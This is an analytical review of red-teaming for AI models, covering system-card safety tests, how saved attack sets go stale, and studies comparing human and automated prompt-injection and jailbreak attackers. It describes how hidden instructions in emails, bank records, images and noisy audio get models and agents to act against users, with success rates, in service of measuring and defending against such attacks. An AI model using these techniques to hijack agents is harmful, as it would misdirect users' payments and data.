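OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the same process for a model that answers speech with speech. The model is old but still a useful example, because OpenAI reports both what human testers found and how it turned some of their findings into tests.

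More than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested versions of GPT-4o from March to June 2024. Ten people started with an early version that gave a single reply to speech or text. Thirty then tested a version that also accepted images and had its first safeguards. In each of the last two rounds, 65 people held longer conversations with nearly finished versions. Testers in the final round talked to the model live through the iPhone app.

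To stop the model imitating users' voices, OpenAI trained it to use only preset voices recorded with actors. It also built a classifier that compares the model's voice with the chosen preset as it speaks and cuts the model off if they don't match. To test the classifier, OpenAI used clips of other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and recordings of people.

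The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in this test. Its precision was 96 per cent in English and 95 per cent in other languages, so about one alarm in 25 was false. The share of false alarms would probably be much higher in real use, where deviations are rare. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the test clips contained a deviation, but if half did, the classifier flagged about 4 per cent of normal clips. At that rate, if one real conversation in a thousand contained a deviation, there would be about 40 false alarms for every correct one. OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier ends some conversations unnecessarily.

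Other tests compared an early version of the model with the released one. The figures are the percentage of correct responses.

| Test | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to identify a speaker from their voice | 83 | 98 |
| Identify the source of a famous quotation | 70 | 83 |
| Respond properly to questions about a speaker's traits | 60 | 84 |

In the last test, the model should refuse to guess how intelligent a speaker is, but may give a cautious answer about their accent. OpenAI had trained the model to do this, so the scores show that the training worked on questions of this kind, but not what would happen if someone found a new way to ask.

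### Written tests read aloud

OpenAI already had many safety tests for text. It reused them for GPT-4o by converting the questions to speech with a generator called Voice Engine and playing the recordings to the model. An automatic judge then scored a transcript of each spoken reply. OpenAI assessed the sound itself only where it mattered directly, as in the tests for imitation.

The card gives two sets of results. The figures below are percentages, and higher is better in both rows.

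| Measure | Main text: written | Main text: spoken | Appendix: written | Appendix: spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided unsafe responses | 95 | 93 | 99 | 100 |
| Avoided refusing harmless requests | 81 | 82 | 89 | 91 |

Both sets support OpenAI's conclusion that the model's refusals carried over from text to speech. But the main text reports that 7 per cent of the spoken replies were unsafe, while the appendix reports almost none. OpenAI describes the two tests in the same words and doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps it used different questions or different versions of the model.

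OpenAI also lists weaknesses of the method. The speech generator may misread equations or code, so a wrong answer could result from the generator's error rather than the model's. A transcript leaves out sound effects and changes of voice. Synthetic speech may also not resemble the way people talk to the model.

OpenAI checked one part of that last problem by repeating a set of safety tests with 27 English voices from a wide range of countries, and found no difference in how the model behaved. The tests did not cover emotional intonation, background noise or several people talking at once.

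Those gaps matter because OpenAI's staff and the outside testers had noticed that the model's safeguards weakened when the recording was poor, noisy or echoing, and when someone interrupted the model. OpenAI calls this evidence anecdotal, but people had found a weakness that the automatic test could not measure because its recordings were all clean. The later Best-of-N study adds to the concern, because randomly changing recordings eventually got harmful responses to most requests.

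Some of these gaps would be easy to close. For example, a program can add traffic noise or a second voice to a synthetic recording. Interruptions are harder to reproduce because their effect may depend on the model's output at that moment, which may differ each time.

### How a saved test goes stale

A new list of saved attacks is a reasonable proxy for the attacks that people will try in future, but it becomes less reliable once the developer trains the model to resist the saved ones.

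Suppose attacks on a model succeed 40 per cent of the time. The developer saves them as a test and trains the next version on similar examples, and success on the saved attacks falls to 1 per cent. The following year, 70 per cent of attackers still use the old techniques, while the rest use new ones that work 40 per cent of the time. The true success rate is then:

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40% = 12.7%

The test still gives 1 per cent. The gap will probably widen as attackers learn which techniques have stopped working and abandon them.

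OpenAI has acknowledged this problem in its tests of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that a model reads on a user's behalf. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 describes two tests, one with the instructions in simulated email and the other with them in function calls, which models use to operate other software. Both tests came from the same data as the training examples, and GPT-5.2 scored nearly perfectly. OpenAI warned that these results overstated the model's robustness because the tests covered only known attacks, not new kinds. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had dropped two older prompt-injection tests by September 2026 because recent models did too well on them.

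A saved test can also favour newer models that have had no training against it. Two equally robust models might each resist 80 per cent of attacks, but not the same ones. If a tester saves only the attacks that beat the first model, that model will score zero on them. The second will look far safer, scoring about 80 per cent if its weaknesses are unrelated to the first's, because the attacks were not chosen to beat it.

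GPT-6 Astra's test of known jailbreaks has this bias, as OpenAI points out. Attacking models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models' lower scores are expected. To check whether Astra could also resist unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that had not supplied any training data. This is a better test of generalisation, although the held-out model's attacks may still resemble those used in training.

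OpenAI still uses some older tests. The cards for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra all report results on the same set of harmful text-and-image requests, which OpenAI introduced with ChatGPT Agent. Reusing these requests makes it easier to notice if a new model has become worse, but gives less information about attacks that people have invented since.

### Amazon's updated tests

*The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025) describes one way to keep tests current. Two of the Nova models read text, images, documents and video, while others generate images or video. Amazon's data analysts and subject experts regularly attacked the models and developed more than 300 techniques for doing so. They tried these techniques separately and in combination, across several languages and types of input. Some attacks hid harmful content in ordinary-looking images.

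Amazon also used automation because there were too many possible combinations to test by hand. Three hundred techniques make 44,850 pairs. Trying each pair once in each of the 15 languages that Amazon emphasised in training would take more than 670,000 attempts, even without varying the image or subject. By comparison, ActiveFence, one of the outside firms that Amazon hired, produced just over 9,700 adversarial prompts with a team of more than 150 experts.

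Amazon's automatic system adapts FLIRT, a method that *FERRET* later used for comparison. It starts with prompts that people have identified as likely to cause violations. A language model writes variations, and the successful ones become examples for the next round. Amazon also uses the system to look for harmless requests that a model refuses. A test that rewards only refusals would miss these cases.

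The automatic judge needs checking here too. In the *FERRET* comparison, people found violations from FLIRT's attacks less than half as often as Llama Guard did. Amazon's version may use a better judge, but Amazon reports neither the judge's error rate nor how often the attacks succeeded.

Amazon adds to its internal tests as people and programs find new failures. It says this prevents the models from becoming too closely fitted to a fixed set of questions, and also checks that old problems haven't returned. However, scores from different months may not be comparable. If a model scores 90 per cent in January and 85 per cent in June, it may have become less safe, or the test may have become harder. Rerunning the January questions alongside the new ones would help to separate the two explanations.

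Amazon also collects examples similar to the failures it finds and uses them in training. This is a sensible way to fix the failures, but it means each new set of test questions starts to become less useful soon after the company learns from it.

### Image generators in current system cards

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports an automatic test of two image generators, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI ran a fixed set of prompts designed to produce forbidden images through the whole service, including the filters that check requests and finished pictures. The results, as percentages of prompts, were:

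| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |
| Flare | 79.4 | 19.2 | 1.41 |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 75.2 | 23.1 | 1.64 |

The new models appear slightly safer than the old one, but none of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. Some categories seem to be very small. The percentages for extremism fit a set of 39 prompts, so the fall from 2.56 per cent to zero may be a difference of one image. The percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193 prompts, with one unsafe image from Sunburst and four from the older model.

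The sexual category also shows how much the service relies on its filters. The filters blocked 89 per cent of those prompts with Sunburst, and only about 10 per cent led to a safe picture. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that changing a filter could greatly alter an attack's success even with the same generator. OpenAI's results therefore apply to this combination of generator and filters, as the company notes.

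An automatic judge labelled the pictures. OpenAI warns that the labels may contain errors but doesn't report how often they agree with human judgements. This omission is serious when the reported failure rate is around 1 per cent, because a judge that missed half the unsafe images would make the service look twice as safe as it is. The card also doesn't give the total number of prompts or mention any manual red-teaming.

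### Models that use a computer

A model that reads a screen and controls a mouse can do harm by following instructions hidden in a web page or email. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of such attacks in OpenAI's own tests, up from 96.23 per cent, presumably for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The security company Gray Swan also tested both models, using 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use software tools or operate a computer. It estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 per cent for Astra.

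The improvement looks smaller in Gray Swan's outside test than in OpenAI's own. OpenAI's figures imply that the failure rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, a factor of 18. If Gray Swan's 15 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, its results would correspond to a fall from about 2.1 to 0.6 per cent per attempt, a factor of about 3.5. This comparison is rough because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI's test used attacks from GPT-Red, an automatic attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models.

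OpenAI ran another test in realistic office software, with no attacker. It gave the models ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, so that a careless action could leak data or spend money. Each task had a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome 18.8 per cent of the time and Astra 3.4 per cent. The rates fell to 8.0 and 3.0 per cent respectively with the instructions that users get by default, which tell the model when to ask for approval.

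People still supply some of the material for these tests. OpenAI used difficult requests from real conversations and from human red-teaming to compare how safely the two models responded. It also tested Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, much as software companies check that a fixed bug hasn't come back.

Anthropic also used Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, and its system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports the best result on it at that point. On tests of coding and computer use, the model scored between two earlier Claude models. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 refused harmful coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

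### Legal and professional requirements

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. Developers must also carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce serious risks. The article doesn't specify whether people or programs should make the attacks, and it sets no maximum success rate for them.

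The European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. It calls for tests in the types of input and output relevant to each risk, and for open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour. Running saved attacks would not count as open-ended testing, because they cover only failures that someone already expects.

OWASP, a non-profit group that sets widely used security standards, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* for security professionals in October 2026. The manual covers multimodal interfaces and AI agents as well as text models. It divides a test into eight phases, from planning to fixing the problems found, and emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes.

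Reproducing a finding can be difficult because a model may respond differently each time. If an attack works on one attempt in five, a developer who tries it once has an 80 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The developer would need 14 attempts to have at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure. Checking a fix is difficult for the same reason. Even if the fix had no effect, ten attempts in a row would fail about 11 per cent of the time.

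A useful report of a failure includes the number of attempts as well as successes, and the version of the model and its safeguards. For a multimodal model, it should also include the original image or recording, so developers can turn the discovery into a test.

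## People and programs attacking the same systems

Most figures for manual and automatic red-teaming come from separate studies with different targets and goals, so differences between the figures may have little to do with whether people or programs made the attacks. In *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026), seven experts and two programs used prompt injection against some of the same AI agents.

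The researchers wanted to test a defence that changes how outside content, such as an email or a bank record, reaches the model. A program converts the content into a black-on-white image of the same words, while the user's request stays as text. Every attack could therefore arrive as text or as an image with identical wording, so the study tests whether attacks transfer between the two forms as well as comparing attackers.

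### Unequal targets and budgets

The experts attacked agents doing simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public test. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the attacker's exact goal, such as sending a payment to a particular account. The simulation records what the agent did, so the test doesn't need a language model as judge.

The experts worked for 144 hours in total and cost about $20,000. They could submit an attack as text or as an image, and they saw the agent's reply and the actions it took. Of the 2,894 strategies they submitted, 386 succeeded against at least one model in at least one form. On average, they submitted one strategy every three minutes, at a cost of about $7 per strategy and $52 per successful one.

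One program used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write short additions to fixed attacks. It had 120 or 200 tries, depending on the test, for each combination of model, task and goal. The other program was an agent that wrote whole attacks and revised them after seeing the results, much as ARMS does. It wrote 225 attacks for each model in each form, and the best five went into the final test.

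Human experts and programs each attacked four models, with only Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini in common. Only the experts attacked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 directly, and only the programs attacked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Kimi-K2.6. The experts worked on 42 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, all in the bank. The programs had 45 pairings in the bank and 30 in a simulated office, though the agent searched on a sample of 25 to save money. The programs also attacked models in a second test, DirectInject, where the hidden instructions are in a document the user supplies.

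### What the attackers found

Zhang and colleagues ran all 386 of the experts' successful strategies on all 42 pairings and counted a pairing as compromised if any strategy worked. They then added the programs' attacks and tried the whole collection on six models. The table gives the percentage of pairings compromised.

| Model | Experts, text | Experts, image | All attackers, text | All attackers, image |
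|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6 | 7.1 | 97.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6 | 21.4 | 83.3 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 16.7 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | – | – | 77.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | – | – | 100.0 | 97.8 |

According to the paper, the last two columns use all 45 bank pairings, so they aren't directly comparable with the experts' results. But for the first four models, the percentages only fit a total of 42. For example, 83.3 per cent is 35 out of 42, but would be about 37.5 out of 45. If the total is 42, the programs' attacks compromised 15 more pairings on GPT-5.4 mini as text and four more as images, and one more on Claude Haiku 4.5 as images.

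The programs added nothing on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, the two models on which the experts also had the least success. This is weak evidence against the programs because they had developed their attacks on other models. They might have found something new if they had been able to search directly on GPT-5.5.

The programs' separate results are harder to compare with the experts' results. The trained attacker succeeded 5.6 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with text, against the experts' 97.6 per cent. But the experts' figure allows hundreds of strategies for each pairing, and repeated attempts alone can greatly raise a success rate. The comparison can also favour the program. The agent's best text attack on GPT-5.4 mini still worked on 21.3 per cent of its 75 pairings when it arrived as an image, while all the experts' strategies together compromised 21.4 per cent of their 42 pairings.

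### The same words in two forms

Image attacks did worse than text attacks on every model in the table, although by only one pairing on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The models could read the images. When the researchers asked ten models to transcribe them, each got at least 97 per cent of the words right.

Models may also favor instructions given as text over those given in images. In a harmless experiment, six models received two conflicting instructions, one as text and the other in an image, such as to write about a cat or about a dog. Each model almost always followed either kind of instruction when it appeared alone, but when the two conflicted, the models were between two and 300 times as likely to follow the text.

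Zhang and colleagues think this happens because developers teach models to follow instructions mainly with text, while images usually appear in training as things to describe. On one open model, Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate of text attacks rose from 2 per cent before the developers' instruction training to 69 per cent afterwards, while that of image attacks rose only from 0 to 5 per cent. The researchers also trained three open models on harmless instructions written in images, and the success rate of image attacks rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. They didn't train a comparison group on the same instructions as text, so some of that rise may reflect a greater tendency to follow any instruction.

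Misreading also explains part of the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly copied only 93 per cent of items such as account numbers and web addresses from images, and a payment to a misread account counts as a failed attack. In a separate test with fixed attacks, the researchers counted attempts as successful even if they got such details wrong. This raised the success rate on GPT-5.4 mini from 7.7 to 12.3 per cent for images and from 29.2 to 32.3 per cent for text, which left most of the gap in place.

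Similarly, when a program read the hidden instructions aloud, the success rate fell from 27 to 1 per cent on one audio model and from about 50 to 16 per cent on another.

Microsoft found that a model refused illegal requests as text but often complied when they came in an image. This is consistent with these results, because the two kinds of attack depend on different behaviours. Illegal requests succeed when the model fails to refuse them, and safety training may protect against images less well than text. Someone who hides instructions in a bank record needs the model to follow them, which it is less likely to do when they are in an image.

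### Text tests as proxies for image tests

A developer with many text attacks might turn them into images to test a vision-language model, but the results for the trained attacker show what this could miss. The table gives percentage success rates for attacks optimised and tried as text, the same attacks shown as images, and attacks optimised as images from the start.

| Test | Model | Text | Text attack shown as image | Optimised as image |
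|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectInject | GPT-5.4 mini | 86.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| DirectInject | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.9 | 14.3 | 56.1 |
| DirectInject | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DirectInject | Kimi-K2.6 | 34.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 mini | 27.8 | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 97.8 | 14.4 | 30.0 |
| AgentDojo | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| AgentDojo | Kimi-K2.6 | 22.2 | 1.1 | 12.2 |

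Testing a model only with converted text attacks can make it look much safer than it is. On Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in DirectInject, converting old text attacks gave a 14 per cent success rate, while searching directly with images gave 56 per cent. On GPT-5.4 mini in AgentDojo, the rates were 1 and 12 per cent respectively.

The agent's results were less consistent. On GPT-5.4 mini in AgentDojo, its text attack had a 21.3 per cent success rate when rendered as an image, while the best attack it developed with images had only a 4.0 per cent success rate. The image search could in principle have found the better attack, so the lower figure reflects a weak search rather than a strong model. It makes sense to run both tests and count a success from either.

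The text rates in the table are all higher than the image rates, so a text test may give a cautious estimate of what the same hidden instructions could do as a plain image. That wouldn't hold for harmful requests, where images sometimes work better, and it may not hold for more elaborate images, because someone who controls a real picture can also choose its layout and surroundings. When Zhang and colleagues put the same words on a mock search page, success fell by a further 6 to 8 points on three models, but another design might raise it. Their defence also doesn't address attacks that are already images, such as those in a screenshot.

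Text tests were also poor at ranking the models. With everyone's attacks combined, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the second most vulnerable of the six models to text and the least vulnerable to images, although only one pairing separated it from Claude Opus 4.7. Its text result depended on a system prompt telling it to act without asking for clarification. With the default prompt, the reported attacks never succeeded, often because the agent put off payments with unclear details.

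### Hundreds of people against one search

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, give two general reasons why success rates for people and programs are hard to compare. They tested 12 defences for language models, using only text.

An open contest attracts beginners as well as experts, so the average submission is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do. A program can make many times more attempts than a person in the same period, so it may succeed sooner even if it needs more attempts.

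Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In one scenario, 9.3 per cent of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, and 23.8 per cent succeeded when the organisers added a filter meant to detect attacks. The filter is unlikely to have made the model so much easier to attack. One possible reason for the increase is that the organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful attack in each challenge, so people who had found one had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. The success rate would then depend partly on how many people did this.

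The researchers compared the contestants with an automatic search as fairly as they could, using 29 scenarios that both had attacked. At least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

In this comparison, often hundreds of people tried a scenario, each starting afresh, while the automated search ran only once. Nasr and colleagues report that the search's results varied a lot between runs, and they expect that several independent runs would have done much better. More queries within one run would probably help less, since the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

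Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 per cent of them, about two more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. The results support using a varied group of people but don't show that a typical person is better than the search.

### Why other comparisons disagree

Li, Han and colleagues (2024) report the strongest result in favour of people in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Experienced testers tried to get harmful answers from versions of the text model Llama 3 8B with extra defences, using 240 requests from HarmBench. Up to three people tried each request, with 30 minutes each. Li and colleagues also ran six automatic attacks and counted a request as a success for the programs if any of the six worked. On the three defences where they ran both,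 people's success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher.

But the people could hold a conversation, while the programs had to succeed in one message. About 92 per cent of the people's successful attacks used more than one turn, so their advantage may have come from conversation rather than human skill. The comparison included no programs that could converse, though several have appeared since. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two sets of rates.

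They also found that automatic attacks were a poor guide to which defence would resist people. In earlier automatic tests, a commercial defence called Cygnet had resisted every attack and looked stronger than a related open defence. But human testers broke Cygnet on 70 per cent of requests, more often than they broke the open defence.

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found the opposite on a public website with 30 text challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for users who worked only by hand. On some creative challenges, however, users working by hand were about five times faster when they succeeded.

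Users chose whether to automate, and those who could write a script may have been more skilled or more determined. Mulla and colleagues' method of sorting sessions probably widened the gap in success rates too. They initially classed any session with ten or fewer requests as manual, so people who quickly gave up would have lowered the manual success rate. In more than half the cases that counted as automated, the user had also attacked the same challenge by hand.

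The strongest recent result for automation comes from GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI trained against several defending models at once (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red earned a reward for a successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new methods.

OpenAI then took scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, removed the attacks that people had written, and had programs write new ones. The target was GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did better when it could test attacks on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did best.

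Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that this doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find scenarios or types of attack that it wouldn't produce. The contest had already supplied the scenarios and goals. OpenAI had also trained GPT-Red on a range of its earlier models, probably including GPT-5.1 or close relatives, so the program may have had an advantage on this target.

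The table shows how much the studies differ.

| Study | Targets | Input | People | Programs | More successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3 8B with added defences | Text | Up to three people, 30 minutes each | Six attacks of one message | People |
| Mulla and colleagues | 30 public challenges, 2024–25 | Text | Website users working by hand | Users' own automation | Programs |
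| Nasr and colleagues | Agents in 29 scenarios, 2025 | Text | Contestants, often hundreds | One search, up to 800 queries | People as a group |
| Wallace and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Text from function calls | Attacks saved from a 2025 contest | GPT-Red, able to query the target | Program |
| Zhang and colleagues | Six agents, 2026 | Text, also shown as images | Seven experts, 144 hours | Two programs with separate budgets | Unclear |

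Automatic attackers have improved since 2024, and the studies by Li and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues fit that trend. But the attackers in one study sought harmful answers from a small open model, while those in the other tried to hijack a commercial agent, so the dates alone can't explain the reversal.

None of the comparisons that clearly favour one side used images. GPT-Red can make image attacks, such as the paper's example of a convincing coffee-shop receipt with a hidden instruction. However, Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on multimodal attacks, long conversations and requests for harmful content, and they don't compare its images with attacks made by people.

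Reusing saved human attacks on newer models can also make automated attacks look better by comparison. When OpenAI ran the contest's human attacks on its later model GPT-5.6, none succeeded except one that the judge had misgraded. GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4 per cent of the scenarios. People might have succeeded in some too if they had been able to study GPT-5.6 and write new attacks.

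### Repeating a procedure and getting the same result

A test may be called reproducible because another tester can follow the same procedure, or because repeating the procedure gives the same result. The first doesn't guarantee the second, since a program can follow identical steps and find different weaknesses each time. Two teams of people can also agree that a model leaks passwords after testing it in quite different ways.

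People can't repeat an exercise exactly, if only because they remember the first attempt. A second group may be more skilled or try harder. Researchers could measure the difference by giving two similar groups the same task, but the studies compared here didn't do this. Li and colleagues brought in another tester only when an earlier attempt had partly succeeded or failed a reviewer's check, so their results don't measure how often two people would independently succeed on the same request.

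Success rates also vary with the instructions. Feffer and colleagues adapted the instructions in their experiment from five exercises with human testers. The success rate was 21.7 per cent when the instructions included examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not. It was 15.1 per cent when they defined the harm and 18.7 per cent when they did not. Medium-length instructions did worse than short or long ones. Because there were only five original sets of instructions, some of these differences may come from other features of the text.

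The type of harm named in the instructions mattered almost as much as the choice of model. A typical change in the type of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of model. These changes would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to about 20 and 21 per cent respectively.

No people took part in the experiment, and the researchers say it can't replace a study of human testers. People might ignore a definition that a language model follows closely, or interpret it in several ways. The result is more direct evidence about automatic tests than about human testers, because a person still writes the instructions that start an automatic test.

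Practitioners don't fully agree on the goal of red-teaming. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who make or use red-teaming datasets for text models. Twenty saw the work as a search for new failures and judged it by measures such as attack success rate, coverage and variety. The other two saw it as detecting inappropriate content and compared results with fixed labels. Two teams with such different aims could attack the same model and produce reports that are hard to compare. Nineteen of the 22 studied only single messages. Most were doctoral students, so company testers may see the work differently.

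Many programs also vary from run to run because they make random choices, as the helper model in OpenRT does. A tester can repeat these choices by fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates them, which is easiest with models on the tester's own machines. A tester who can't control a hosted model's randomness can run the whole search several times and report the range, as Wallace and colleagues did with three runs in one of their tests.

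Hosted models can also change or disappear. During the 400 days covered by Mulla and colleagues, the website replaced the models behind some challenges as providers retired old models or released new ones. A success in the first month and a failure in the last might therefore involve different models, even if the challenge name was the same. Most of the models in the prompt-injection study by Zhang and colleagues are also commercial, so nobody will be able to repeat the tests on those models once the companies withdraw them.

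Changing the judge can change a result even when the attacks and replies stay the same, as it did in the RISE study of image generators. Mulla and colleagues had a related problem when they used language models to identify automated sessions. Claude 3.7 identified 580 and GPT-4o identified 881. The researchers counted a session as automated if either model flagged it, but a stricter rule would have produced a different set to compare. Tests like AgentDojo largely avoid this problem, although Nasr and colleagues found some mistakes in its automatic checks and had people decide the contestants' appeals.

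Other researchers also need the attacks to check the results. Li and colleagues published 537 successful conversations after removing sensitive material, so anyone can try them on a new model. Feffer and colleagues plan to share their attacks only on request and haven't yet named the commercial model they used to repeat the experiment. Withholding dangerous prompts is reasonable, but outsiders then have to trust the reported rates. A trusted third party could hold the prompts and rerun them, which would allow some checking without making the prompts public.

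A saved attack is probably the easiest thing to reproduce, whether a person or a program wrote it. The search that found it is much harder to repeat. For a program, this matters most when the search finds no attacks, because if a second run with a different random seed finds ten, the first result was mostly luck.

### Scale and cost

Programs are better at producing large numbers of attacks. The cost is harder to judge, because researchers usually report what they paid people but seldom the full cost of a program. Zhang and colleagues report how much the experts cost but not how much the programs did, although they say that cost limited the agent's search. Some practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also mentioned the price of calling commercial models in large experiments.

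Suppose a company spends $20,000 developing a program that then makes attacks for 50 cents each, while people charge $7 per attack, about what the seven experts cost per attack. The program becomes cheaper per attack after about 3,100 attacks. But if only one in 200 of its attacks works, each success costs $100, excluding development, compared with $52 for the experts. The program would need to succeed about twice as often to match them on that measure.

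Training an automated attacker is easier to justify when a company can use it on many models. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with roughly as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model, which is far beyond most testers' budgets. It can spread that cost over every later model that it tests or trains with GPT-Red. An outside group checking only one product might get more from a few days of work by human experts.

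Companies still pay people to attack AI systems. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan opened its largest competition yet in October 2026. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for prompt-injection attacks on AI agents. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did in 2024, when the best contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. He said fewer people are now able and willing to do the work, and the company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to bring in more.
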